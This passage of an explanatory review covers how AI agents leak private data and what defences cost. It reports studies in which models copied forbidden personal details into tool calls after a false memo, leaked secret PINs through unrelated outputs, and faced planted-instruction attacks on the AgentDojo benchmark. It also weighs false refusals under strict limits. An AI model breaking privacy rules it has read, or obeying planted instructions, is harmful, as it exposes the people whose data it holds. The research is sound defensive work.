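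A filter that searched for Oskar's name, balance or payment status would let all twenty replies through. It could weaken the evidence by replacing a random half of the endings with the result of a coin toss. The probabilities would then be 0.55 and 0.45, and the same twelve endings would give odds of only 2.2 to 1, so Olga would need more replies to become equally sure. The filter could also remove this trace by giving every reply the same ending, but the invoice might also affect the replies' length or wording.

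Olga's task would be harder in practice than in the example. There, she already knows the probabilities, which she would otherwise have to learn by studying the model. The replies are also independent, whereas an assistant usually reads its own earlier replies before writing the next one.

A filter can even reveal a secret that the model's own output did not. Suppose a model keeps a secret digit, 7, and users can ask it for random digits. The model picks all ten digits equally often, so its output reveals nothing about the secret. If a filter deletes every 7, the released digits now depend on the secret, and after 50 of them there is about a 97.5% chance that 7 is the only digit that hasn't appeared.

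### Copies in tool calls

Models also disclose information by simply copying it. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens in the arguments of tool calls, which many applications don't show to the user. They gave a model an invented person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked it to prepare a neutral product offer. The experiment's rules prohibited sending these details, but most sessions included a memo falsely claiming that the offer required them.

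The test combined six levels of pressure from the memo with four versions of the privacy rule. Each of five models completed one session per combination, for 120 sessions in total. A session counted as a disclosure if the call contained at least one of the four details word for word.

| Privacy rule shown to the model | Sessions with a disclosure | Rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 | 66.7% (48.8–80.8%) |
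| Keep data to a minimum | 18 of 30 | 60.0% (42.3–75.4%) |
| Do not send these four details | 14 of 30 | 46.7% (30.2–63.9%) |
| The same ban, tied to purpose and destination and overriding any memo | 8 of 30 | 26.7% (14.2–44.4%) |

The models in the first row had no visible rule to follow, so that row doesn't measure disobedience. In 40 of the 90 sessions in the other three rows, models broke a rule they had read. Calls that contained prohibited details included an average of 3.25 of the four.

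The fall from 66.7% to 26.7% is too large to attribute to chance, though the intervals for neighbouring rules overlap. The strictest rule also affected models differently. Under it, two DeepSeek models disclosed nothing in 12 sessions, while three Claude models disclosed something in 8 of 18. Six sessions per model for each rule, all on one type of task, are not enough to rank the models. The disclosure figures may also be slightly low, because 11 responses, ten of them from Claude Haiku 4.5, contained no readable tool call and so could not count as disclosures.

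The filter has to inspect the arguments of the tool calls, because one that checked only the model's explanation would have missed many of the disclosures. The DeepSeek models made prohibited calls in 26 sessions, and the accompanying text never mentioned making an exception to the rule.

Dong and colleagues built a monitor that searches the arguments of each tool call for protected values before the tool runs. When it finds one, it checks whether the value may go into that field, for that purpose and to that destination. It takes these facts from the application's own records, so a false claim in a memo can't change the decision. The monitor also recognizes conversions that a developer has registered. For example, if an income of $175,000 is registered as "premium" tier, the monitor can block the word "premium" where income is prohibited.

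In one test the monitor blocked all 12 prohibited calls. In another it blocked all nine prohibited calls and allowed the three permitted ones. Both tests replayed prepared calls based on 12 existing sessions, with complete information about where each value came from. They show that the code works as designed, but not how often it would succeed with new calls from a working agent. The monitor can't catch a paraphrase or a conversion that nobody has registered.

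### Traces left after filtering

Dong and colleagues also tested whether a secret could influence the output without being copied into it. They changed only the person's income, forbade two DeepSeek models to use it, and checked whether the product tier changed. The tier was "standard" in all 60 calls. When the rule allowed income to determine the tier, the models followed the prescribed mapping in all 30 calls, so the test could have detected an influence on that field. A secret in the context therefore doesn't necessarily affect every part of the output.

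In this test, almost all pairs of calls with different incomes differed somewhere in their text, but so did every pair with the same income. A difference is therefore evidence that the secret income influenced the text only if it exceeds this ordinary variation.

*LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) reports such a difference in a task with more varied output. The researchers put a four-digit PIN in the instructions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and told it not to reveal the PIN. They then asked it for ten random even numbers. They collected 50 lists for each of four PINs and 50 with no PIN. Because they had a copy of the model, they could calculate how likely each list was under each of the five conditions and choose the condition that made it most likely, much as Olga does with the endings.

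From a single list, they chose correctly in 193 of 250 trials (77.2%), compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Only about 2% of the lists contained the PIN. Accuracy stayed above 73% after the researchers also removed lists containing the PIN's digits in another order or a number that differed from it by one digit. Their filter used the true PIN, which gave it an advantage over a filter that must infer what is secret.

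Several lists revealed more than one. In another test with 50 new PINs, the researchers used about 20 filtered lists for each PIN and considered all 10,000 possible values. They identified 24 PINs exactly, and the correct value was among their five best guesses for 36.

Stronger instructions reduced the leak without removing it:

| Instruction to the model | Correct identifications (chance: 20%) |
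|---|---|
| Do not reveal the password | 79.2% |
| Do not let it affect the numbers | 60.0% |
| Act as if there were no password | 50.4% |
| The output will be audited for leakage | 44.0% |

The 79.2% figure comes from a repeat of the first test. Accuracy fell to chance only when the researchers asked for whole numbers from 1 to 10. In that case, the model produced almost the same list whatever the PIN was, which is close to what noninterference requires.

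Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the model's choice of numbers, a more refined version of the coin toss above. They recovered four of six PINs without noise, one with moderate noise, and none with strong noise. But the tests with noise also ran the model at lower numerical precision, so the noise may not explain the whole difference.

The experiment shows that the channel exists, but the conditions favoured the observer, who had the model itself and knew the form of the secret and the wording of the instructions. All the main tasks produced numbers, so the results don't show how much an ordinary email would reveal about an invoice. The method worked much less well when a different model did the calculations, and two other small models leaked less than Qwen3-8B.

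### Secrets that models avoid mentioning

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) studied eight proprietary models without access to their internal probabilities. All eight refused to state a secret number when asked directly, but the researchers could still reconstruct short secret numbers, in some cases completely, from the models' answers to harmless requests. For GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, reconstruction was no better than chance when the secret had four digits or more.

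Fairoze and colleagues suspect that the instruction to keep a number secret helps cause the leak. A model that follows it tends to avoid the number, even in answers where it could have appeared by coincidence. The number can then be inferred from its absence, as with the filter that deleted every 7. Models that avoided the number more generally leaked more, though this pattern comes mainly from the gap between the resistant models and the rest.

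A further test supports this explanation. When the context contained several numbers of the same length, only the protected one could be recovered at a rate above chance. Oskar's balance might therefore leave no measurable trace in Olga's email if nobody had told the assistant to protect it. But without that instruction, the assistant might be more likely to quote the balance outright, which would be a much worse disclosure.

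On Claude Opus 4.6, the most emphatic secrecy instruction produced the most leakage, and casual wordings produced almost none. Stronger instructions helped on Qwen3-8B, but both the model and the instructions were different. Two of the instructions given to Qwen3-8B told it to ignore the password, whereas an emphatic demand for confidentiality may lead a model to avoid the value more consistently. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily with every wording, so a firm can't assume that either approach will work on its own model.

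The study also covered facts about a person, such as a health condition or a financial event. A model used to look for such facts in Claude Opus 4.6's answers detected 8.2% of those in Opus's context, with false alarms in 2.4% of cases where the fact was absent. At the same false alarm rate, a detector trained on Opus's answers found 14.0%. An output filter that checks meaning would presumably miss the same traces as the first detector. However, the test used a single invented user, and both detectors missed most of the facts.

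Fairoze and colleagues conclude that a defence must make the model's outputs roughly independent of the protected value, an approximate form of noninterference. They suggest training for this when the possible secrets form a small, known set. For example, a model could learn to produce a secret four-digit number as often as any other four-digit number. Nobody can list all the possible values of secrets in ordinary language, and it is unclear whether training on many examples would protect new ones.

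### Where filters are useful

For most recipients, copying is a much larger risk than hidden traces. In the email-endings example, one reply raises Olga's confidence only from 50% to 60%, whereas a sentence that quotes Oskar's balance reveals it completely. A filter with access to the balance can catch that sentence, and Olga is unlikely to study the model or collect hundreds of replies.

Filtering would have helped in one of Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiments. When they asked Qwen3-8B for software-style identifiers, about 56% of its outputs contained the PIN, and a search for those four digits would have blocked all of those outputs. The rest might still carry a trace of the PIN, but an observer would need the model and a calculation to use that trace.

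The balance of risks is different for a password or access key in a public assistant. Such a secret has a known format, stays valuable for a long time and may attract someone willing to ask thousands of questions. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend keeping credentials out of any context the model uses to write text for outsiders, as the firm already does with Dana's access token.

When the model does need the secret, the firm can limit how much the model's output can vary. If the assistant must choose one of four standard replies, each reply can reveal at most two bits of information, because two yes-or-no answers are enough to tell four options apart. A 200-word email can reveal far more. The two-bit limit holds however the model chooses, but it applies to each reply, so the firm also has to limit the number of replies.

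### Deleting text from the conversation

The firm could instead remove Oskar's invoice once the assistant no longer needs it. An ordinary conversation doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The model has access to the invoice only because the software includes it in the context, so removing it from there stops it from directly influencing later answers.

A deleted invoice can still influence later answers through text the model wrote while the invoice was in its context. Suppose the assistant told Dana, "Oskar is two months behind, so I would write to him first." Deleting the invoice leaves that sentence in the conversation, and the model reads it before its next answer.

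Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, found this problem in three commercial assistants. ChatGPT repeated a fact that a user had asked it to forget. In Copilot, the user also removed the fact from saved memories, but it remained in the chat history. Gemini lets users delete individual prompts, but its replies to them can still contain the information.

Text can also outlast a context that keeps only the latest messages. In one of Ohrimenko's examples, the model sees the last five:

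1. The user's first message says that they live in Paris.
2. The model's reply in message 4 depends on that fact.
3. When the model writes message 8, it can no longer see message 1, but it can see message 4.
4. Message 8 therefore still contains information about where the user lives.

Asking a model to forget is especially ineffective, because a model can't delete anything from its own context. Ohrimenko gave two small OpenAI models ten facts about each of 100 invented people, asked them to remove one fact per person, and then asked about that fact. For comparison, software called DeLLM deleted the fact, every reply written while the fact was in the context, every reply based on those replies, and so on.

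| Method | Correct answers, GPT-4.1 nano | Correct answers, GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to forget | 96% | 98.5% |
| Delete the fact and all dependent replies | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Never give the model the fact | 1% | 1.7% |

On a second set of facts, GPT-5 nano's recall rose from 89% to 95% after the requests to forget. Ohrimenko suggests this happened because each request repeated the fact closer to the question.

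Tracking dependencies works better than searching for messages that resemble the unwanted fact. In a smaller test with 20 of the people, a search broad enough to match DeLLM's deletion rate also removed much else, and accuracy on the facts the user wanted to keep fell to 25.8%, while with DeLLM it stayed at 100%.

DeLLM avoids large deletions by giving the model only the five most relevant earlier messages for each reply. If the model instead saw the previous reply each time it wrote a new one, deleting one message would require deleting everything that followed. Dana's assistant resends the whole conversation on every round, so to remove Oskar's invoice properly, the firm would have to delete every reply the model wrote after reading it.

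### Regenerating text without the record

If the deleted text was useful, the firm can have the model write it again from a context that doesn't contain Oskar's record. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, give a short proof that this works. They treat anything a model writes as the result of three inputs:

text = W(context, weights, randomness)

If the context contains neither the secret nor anything derived from it, and the other inputs don't depend on the secret, the text the model writes can't depend on it either. The same argument applies to any later text written from that text. The released output then has the same probabilities whatever the secret is, so it satisfies noninterference. Filtering a draft written after the model has read the secret can't ensure this.

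For Olga's email, the new context would contain Dana's original request and Olga's invoice. It must not contain instructions written by the assistant that read both invoices, because an instruction such as "remind Olga, but don't mention that Oskar hasn't paid" would put the secret in the new context.

The firm would also have to regenerate every message to Olga, not only those a filter flagged, because the unflagged drafts would still come from a model that had read Oskar's invoice. Their endings would still follow the probabilities in the first example. Regeneration also can't hide that an email arrived, which can itself reveal information.

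#### Memories that outlast a session

Many assistants store summaries and facts for later conversations, so deletion has to cover these too. In Ameur and colleagues' example, Alice tells an assistant her new door code. The assistant saves the code as a fact and writes a summary of the day. A week later, it uses the summary to update her profile. If Alice deletes her message, the fact, the summary and the profile remain, and copies may also remain in backups or unused parts of the database.

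The researchers had a model write memories of ten long conversations that contained 71 planted secrets. They deleted the messages with the secrets and then searched everything left in storage, using any decryption keys that remained. After ordinary deletion they recovered 70 of the secrets. When they encrypted each item with its own key and destroyed the key of the deleted message, they still recovered 67, all through text the model had written.

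The researchers recovered none with their own system, Linera, in which the key to each memory depends on the keys to everything the model read when writing it. Destroying the key to Alice's message makes the fact, the summary and the profile entry unreadable at once, including any copies in backups. When a variant of the system recorded only the three sources most similar to each memory, the researchers could still find the subject of 13 secrets, because the model had used sources that the variant missed.

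The cost of the full version depends on how much the model reads for each memory. If it reads f messages and users later delete a random share p of all messages, the memory survives with a probability of about:

(1 − p)^f

When users delete 1% of messages, a memory based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, but one based on 100 has only a 37% chance. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages removed 73.0% of the memories when the model summarized whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, but only 3.8% when it read four messages at a time.

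Having the model regenerate the affected summaries from the remaining messages restored most of what the assistant lost. With whole-session summaries, deleting 1% of messages cut the assistant's accuracy score from 27.8 to 13.8 on questions it should still have been able to answer. Regeneration raised the score to 27.9 and took 19 minutes for 169 sessions. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, so the number of secrets they copied may not be typical, but the proof doesn't depend on model size.

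### Information that deletion can't reach

Ameur and colleagues identify three limits that no method of deleting stored text can overcome. The model's weights may already contain the information from training. Another source may repeat it, as when Olga's own file has a note that she offered to pay Oskar's overdue invoice. And someone may have copied it out of the system before the deletion.

The last limit matters most when a person loses access during a session. Suppose the firm moves Oskar from Dana to a colleague at 11:00, after her assistant has read his invoice. What the firm can still do depends on how far the information has travelled:

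| Where Oskar's details are | What the firm can do |
|---|---|
| Only in the billing database | Refuse Dana's next query |
| In the assistant's context | Delete the invoice and everything the model wrote after reading it |
| In a saved summary | Delete it and have the model write a new one from the remaining records |
| In an email waiting to go out | Ask the mail service to cancel it |
| In an email that Olga has received | Tell Oskar and ask Olga to delete it, without being able to make her |

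The fourth row is easy to get wrong because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, withdrawing an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request that another service has already accepted. If Dana's assistant handed the email to the mail service at 10:59, the service may still send it at 11:05. To stop the email, the firm has to ask the service to cancel it, and not every service can.

Sometimes the firm won't know which row applies. If the connection fails just after the assistant submits the email, the service may or may not have sent it. Withdrawing Dana's access prevents a second attempt but doesn't show whether the first email was sent. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the request and its unknown outcome until the service can confirm what happened. Until then, the firm should assume that Olga has seen Oskar's balance.

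## What do stricter restrictions cost in completed work?

Blocking an email before it is sent is easier than recalling it, but a check strict enough to block every bad email will also block some legitimate ones. People who favor leaving such decisions to the model see this as the main weakness of hard limits, since nobody can write rules in advance for every task a general assistant will receive.

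Some of their opponents reply that the losses are shrinking as models get better at working within limits. Others think the losses are justified. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that if a model refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time, an attacker can still exploit the remaining 1%. The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that a well-behaved model reduces the burden on other defences, but argues that security must not rely on the model alone.

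### The AgentDojo benchmark

Many measurements come from AgentDojo, which simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and Slack. The version that Costa and colleagues used has 97 user tasks, such as booking a hotel or paying a bill, and 36 injection tasks, in which an attacker uses planted text to try to make the agent do something for them. Code checks whether the agent achieved the user's goal and, separately, whether it achieved the attacker's. The completion rate is the share of user tasks that pass the first check.

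AgentDojo was designed to test resistance to planted instructions, and it has no labels for who may read each email or file. Costa and colleagues added their own labels, marking a field as untrusted if any injection task targeted it. Their results are therefore better evidence of how much distrusting outside text reduces task completion than of how much keeping Oskar's balance from Olga does.

### Tool limits

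The tests of tool limits found little or no loss of completed work, but most left out the conditions in which a loss is likely.

| System | Test | Completed tasks | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent (2025) | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | About as many as without it | 6% of policy changes need approval |
| AgenTRIM (2026) | AgentDojo | More than without it | About 1.85 times the running time and twice the expense |
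| MiniScope (2025) | Invented requests to ten real services | No measurement | 1% to 6% more running time |
| Risk-aware gating (2026) | 182 synthetic tasks, scripted agent | 100% with and without it | More steps on some tasks |

In the Progent test, Shi and colleagues let the agent use non-sensitive, read-only tools freely and assumed the user would approve every request for more permissions. In practice, a firm might restrict reading, and a user might refuse a request or take an hour to answer it. The agent completed fewer tasks when the researchers kept the initial policy fixed, so a policy written only from the user's request does block some legitimate work. When other models replaced GPT-4o, Progent reduced task completion only marginally, if at all.

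Agents complete less work under cruder restrictions. AgentDojo includes a defence that asks a model, before the task starts, which tools the agent will need and removes the rest. Shi and colleagues found that this defence lost more completed work than Progent and also stopped fewer attacks. They attribute this to the fact that it can only remove a tool completely or allow it with any arguments.

AgenTRIM's gain probably comes from how it organizes the work rather than from restriction itself. It divides the work into short steps and keeps a summary of progress, and completion fell significantly when its developers removed the summary. An unrestricted agent with the same steps and summary might have done just as well.

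Iyer and Babu also tested seven hosted models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B. All seven completed every task that required a risky tool, under both risk-aware gating and a similar filter that ignored risk. Risk-aware gating used about 17% more text per task because the agent sometimes needed an extra step to establish authorization. But when the researchers lowered the penalty for risk from 2 to 0.5, their scripted agent completed only 89% of tasks, and the gate blocked half of the tasks that needed authorization.

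### Record limits

A correct row policy shouldn't block any task the user has a right to do. It mainly causes delay and incomplete search results. Baig and colleagues found that the delay can be slight or last several seconds, depending on how developers write the filter.

When a document search filters out forbidden results only after retrieving them, it has to retrieve more documents for users who may read fewer of them. If a letter's relevance is unrelated to who handles the customer, retrieving 250 letters gives Dana an average of ten that she may read, but about 46% of searches give her fewer than ten. To be 95% sure of finding ten, the software would have to retrieve about 390 letters and check whether she may read each one. For a supervisor who may read 80% of the letters, retrieving 16 would be enough.

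A filter that runs before the search avoids this waste, but if its copy of the permissions is out of date, it can hide a new customer's letters from Dana. The assistant may then finish the task with a wrong answer, which a simple count of completed tasks could miss.

### Context limits

Information-flow control causes much larger losses. Costa and colleagues ran AgentDojo with GPT-4o and no attacks, both with and without the policy checks. The last column shows the average across the four environments.

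| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| Fides, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| Fides, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Adding checks to the ordinary planner halved its completion rate. Fides, which hides restricted data in variables, had a completion rate about 8 percentage points higher than the ordinary planner with checks, but still 34 points lower than the ordinary planner without them.

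About 24 of those 34 points were lost before any check refused anything. GPT-4o confused the variables' names and didn't consistently use the separate model that reads the variables. In the travel environment, where the checks rarely interfered, these errors made Fides much worse than the ordinary planner.

Better models reduce this part of the loss. Without checks, Fides running on OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, had a completion rate only 6.3 percentage points below the ordinary planner's. With checks, it completed 68% of tasks in the travel environment using o1 and 41% using GPT-4o. Both models date from 2024, so the loss may well be smaller with newer ones.

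The policy itself causes the other part of the loss, which a better model can't simply remove. In many of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Fides treats the file as untrusted, so once the agent has read it, the policy blocks a payment or a change to the user's details. A rule based on the source of the text can't distinguish the bill the user wants to pay from one an attacker has planted. About 44% of banking tasks, 43% of Slack tasks and 5% of workspace tasks depend on what the agent finds in the data. Fides could complete some of these tasks by having the separate model answer only yes or no, but the researchers left that feature out of this test.

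Attacks also reduce how much work an unprotected agent completes, which makes the loss from restrictions look smaller. With instructions planted in the data, the ordinary planner without checks fell from 84.3% of tasks completed to 72.0%, while Fides with checks stayed at about 50%. The gap narrowed from 34 points to 22.

The comparison published with AgenTRIM, a rival to CaMeL, describes CaMeL's completion rate as very low. It also reports that CaMeL and another defence take about three to nine times as long to run as usual.

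FlowSeal appears to sacrifice much less completed work. In tests that Shim and colleagues published in September 2026, it completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, while the best of five prompt-based defences completed 75.9%. FlowSeal leaves the agent's planning alone and checks only what the agent writes or shares, so the model doesn't have to learn to use variables. It also doesn't try to stop planted instructions, which Fides's checks mainly did when tested. FlowSeal leaves doubtful cases to a model, so some of the work it preserves depends on the kind of judgment that hard limits are meant to replace.

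### How labels block later work

The drop in the second row of the table occurs because the ordinary planner gives everything the model writes the combined label of everything it has read. Each new item can make that label stricter but never looser. In Slack, one untrusted message was often enough to block the rest of the task.

Lists of permitted readers shrink in the same way. Suppose Dana's assistant works through her morning's requests in one conversation:

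| The assistant reads | Who may read it | Who may receive what it writes next |
|---|---|---|
| A public price list | Everyone | Everyone |
| The staff holiday calendar | All staff | All staff |
| The support team's plan | Dana, Eva, their supervisor | Dana, Eva, their supervisor |
| Olga's invoice | Dana, Olga | Dana |

Dana then asks the assistant to send the public price list to a new customer. The check blocks the email because the invoice and the plan are still in the context, even though the email would contain nothing private. It also blocks a note to Eva about the team's plan, although she is allowed to read the plan.

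In a long conversation, even generous permissions lead to this result. Suppose Eva may read 90% of the items that the assistant opens, and her right to one item is independent of her right to the next. The probability that she may still receive the assistant's output after n items is:

0.9ⁿ

After 20 items it is about 12%. Real permissions tend to go together, so the decline would usually be slower.

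### Ways to recover the lost work

The firm could start a new conversation for each request. This restores the full list of recipients, but the assistant also forgets everything useful from earlier requests. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on an issue in GitLab, a service for software projects, and then to summarize the same issue. They write that resetting the context between the two requests is secure but can lose useful work.

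#### Separate sub-agents

The main assistant could instead give each sensitive item to a sub-agent with its own context. One sub-agent reads Olga's invoice and emails her, another does the same for Oskar, and the main assistant is told only that both have finished. It can still send information to almost all the same recipients as before.

This works when Dana's request divides into independent parts. If she wants to know which of the two Bergs owes more, one agent has to read both invoices, and its answer carries both labels. Dividing the work can also cause failures. When Shi and colleagues replaced a single agent with a coordinator and six specialists, task completion fell slightly even without Progent, probably because of inefficient coordination among the agents.

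#### Finer labels

Labeling each field, as Fides already does, restricts the assistant less than labeling the whole record. If Olga's invoice number is harmless but her balance is private, the assistant can read the number without shortening the list.

Someone has to label every field, and a wrong label either blocks work or leaks data. Finer labels also give the model more hidden values to track, which GPT-4o struggled to do. Finer labels don't help once the model has read a private field along with a harmless one.

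#### Approval by a person

Dana could glance at the email with the price list and approve it. In the Progent tests, successful attacks fell to zero when a human reviewer checked the first policy and every expansion. But Shi and colleagues assumed the reviewer had strong security awareness and would never allow unrestricted payments. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that a user may not understand a permission prompt and may approve a harmful action by mistake.

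Broader permissions mean fewer confirmation prompts. In a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, MiniScope asked a simulated user for confirmation about a quarter as often as a system that asked about each operation separately. It asked less often because each approval covered a group of related operations, which also gave the agent more access than the task required.

#### A route that needs less access

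Some refusals are avoidable because the agent didn't need the data that triggered them. In one Slack task, the user named the channel, but GPT-4o still fetched the list of all channels. Because the list contained untrusted text, the policy blocked the agent's next step. Costa and colleagues suggest telling the planner about labels and policies so that it can avoid fetching data it doesn't need. In another task, the user wanted a password reset link from an email. Fides's planner couldn't see which senders were trusted; if it could, it might have returned the right link.

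Iyer and Babu's gating ranks a longer route of low-risk steps above a short, risky one. Each extra step takes time and can go wrong. Some tasks have no safer route. For example, an agent has to read a file to pay the bill in it.

### What completion rates leave out

A completion rate counts all unfinished tasks the same way, whatever the reason they weren't finished. Costa and colleagues examined the tasks that Fides failed and found that in most cases the policy had blocked them as intended. Those blocks are false refusals if the firm would have wanted the agent to act on an untrusted file, and successes if it wouldn't.

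Some successes are also accidental. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The subject of the relevant transaction was hidden in a variable, so the agent guessed from the large amount that it was suspicious and changed the password. AgentDojo counted the task as complete. A simpler planner that could not read hidden data still passed some tasks that required reading it, partly by guessing and partly because the right outcome was to do nothing.

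Surapani and colleagues observe that the field has no agreed criteria for judging least-privilege systems. They propose measuring wrongly refused requests, delay and the burden on users, as well as the attacks prevented. They also propose checking that a system works with a firm's existing identity software and keeps its audit records intact.

The effort of writing policies is even harder to find in the results. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) lists this effort among the main drawbacks of tool rules, along with the risk that a policy error creates a vulnerability or breaks something that worked. Narrow credentials can also complicate a workflow and make the agent less able to work alone. Shi and colleagues reduced attacks on a second benchmark to zero with hand-written rules, but a firm would also want to know how many hours such rules take to write and maintain.

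Software cannot always calculate a complete access policy, because some tasks have more than one minimal set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* reports that this is true of about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's services, and 3.2% of tasks on Google's services. The sets always permit different operations, so someone has to choose between them. Microsoft's privilege scale is a poor guide because it gives the same level to a permission that reaches 11 parts of the interface and one that reaches 355.

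### Comparisons that don't hold

The baselines differ too much to rank these systems by their published figures. Fides's gain of 8 points is over a planner with the same checks, not over an unrestricted agent. FlowSeal's loss of 3.5 points is relative to the best of five other defences, so it doesn't measure the total loss from adding protection. The 100% in Iyer and Babu's main test comes from a scripted agent that could always complete its tasks if the right tools were visible.

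Results on AgentDojo aren't always comparable. Shi and colleagues report that Progent preserved task completion with GPT-4o, while the comparison published with AgenTRIM reports a clear loss. That comparison took the other systems' results from their own papers instead of running every system under the same conditions. Researchers also change the benchmark. Shi and colleagues removed two injection tasks and manually corrected the scoring of another, and Costa and colleagues made their own corrections.

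### A common test

A fair test would give the same current models the same tasks under limits on tools, records and context, separately and together, and would include a model that relies on its own discretion and an output filter. Each system would also need to be tested with its software in place but every request allowed. Costa and colleagues' results without checks provide this comparison for Fides. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) runs AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks on a secure operating-system kernel and includes a control to show whether moving to the kernel alone changes the results.

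The tasks should come with agreed answers about who may read each item and which requests the agent should refuse. Some tasks should be long, because labels cause the most trouble after the agent has handled many items. Others should require the agent to act on outside instructions, because those tasks provide the strongest argument for allowing discretion. Policy writers shouldn't see the tasks beforehand, and researchers should record how many hours the writers spend. Real users should answer the approval requests, including a few harmful ones.

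The researchers could then compare how much work each system completes at the same rate of improper disclosure. If a system with hard limits completed nearly as many tasks as a model with discretion, the objection to hard limits would be much weaker. If it did much worse only on tasks that require following outside instructions, a firm could keep the limits and have a person handle those tasks.

Where a real gap remained, the choice would depend on what a disclosure costs the firm. A limit is worth its price if:

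cost of one disclosure ÷ value of one completed task > tasks lost ÷ disclosures prevented

Suppose a limit blocks 50 legitimate tasks out of 1,000 and prevents one disclosure. The limit is worthwhile if that disclosure would do more harm than losing the 50 tasks. That is probably true for a customer's bank details but not for the time of a team meeting, so the same firm could reasonably apply the limit to bank details and leave meeting times to the model's judgment.
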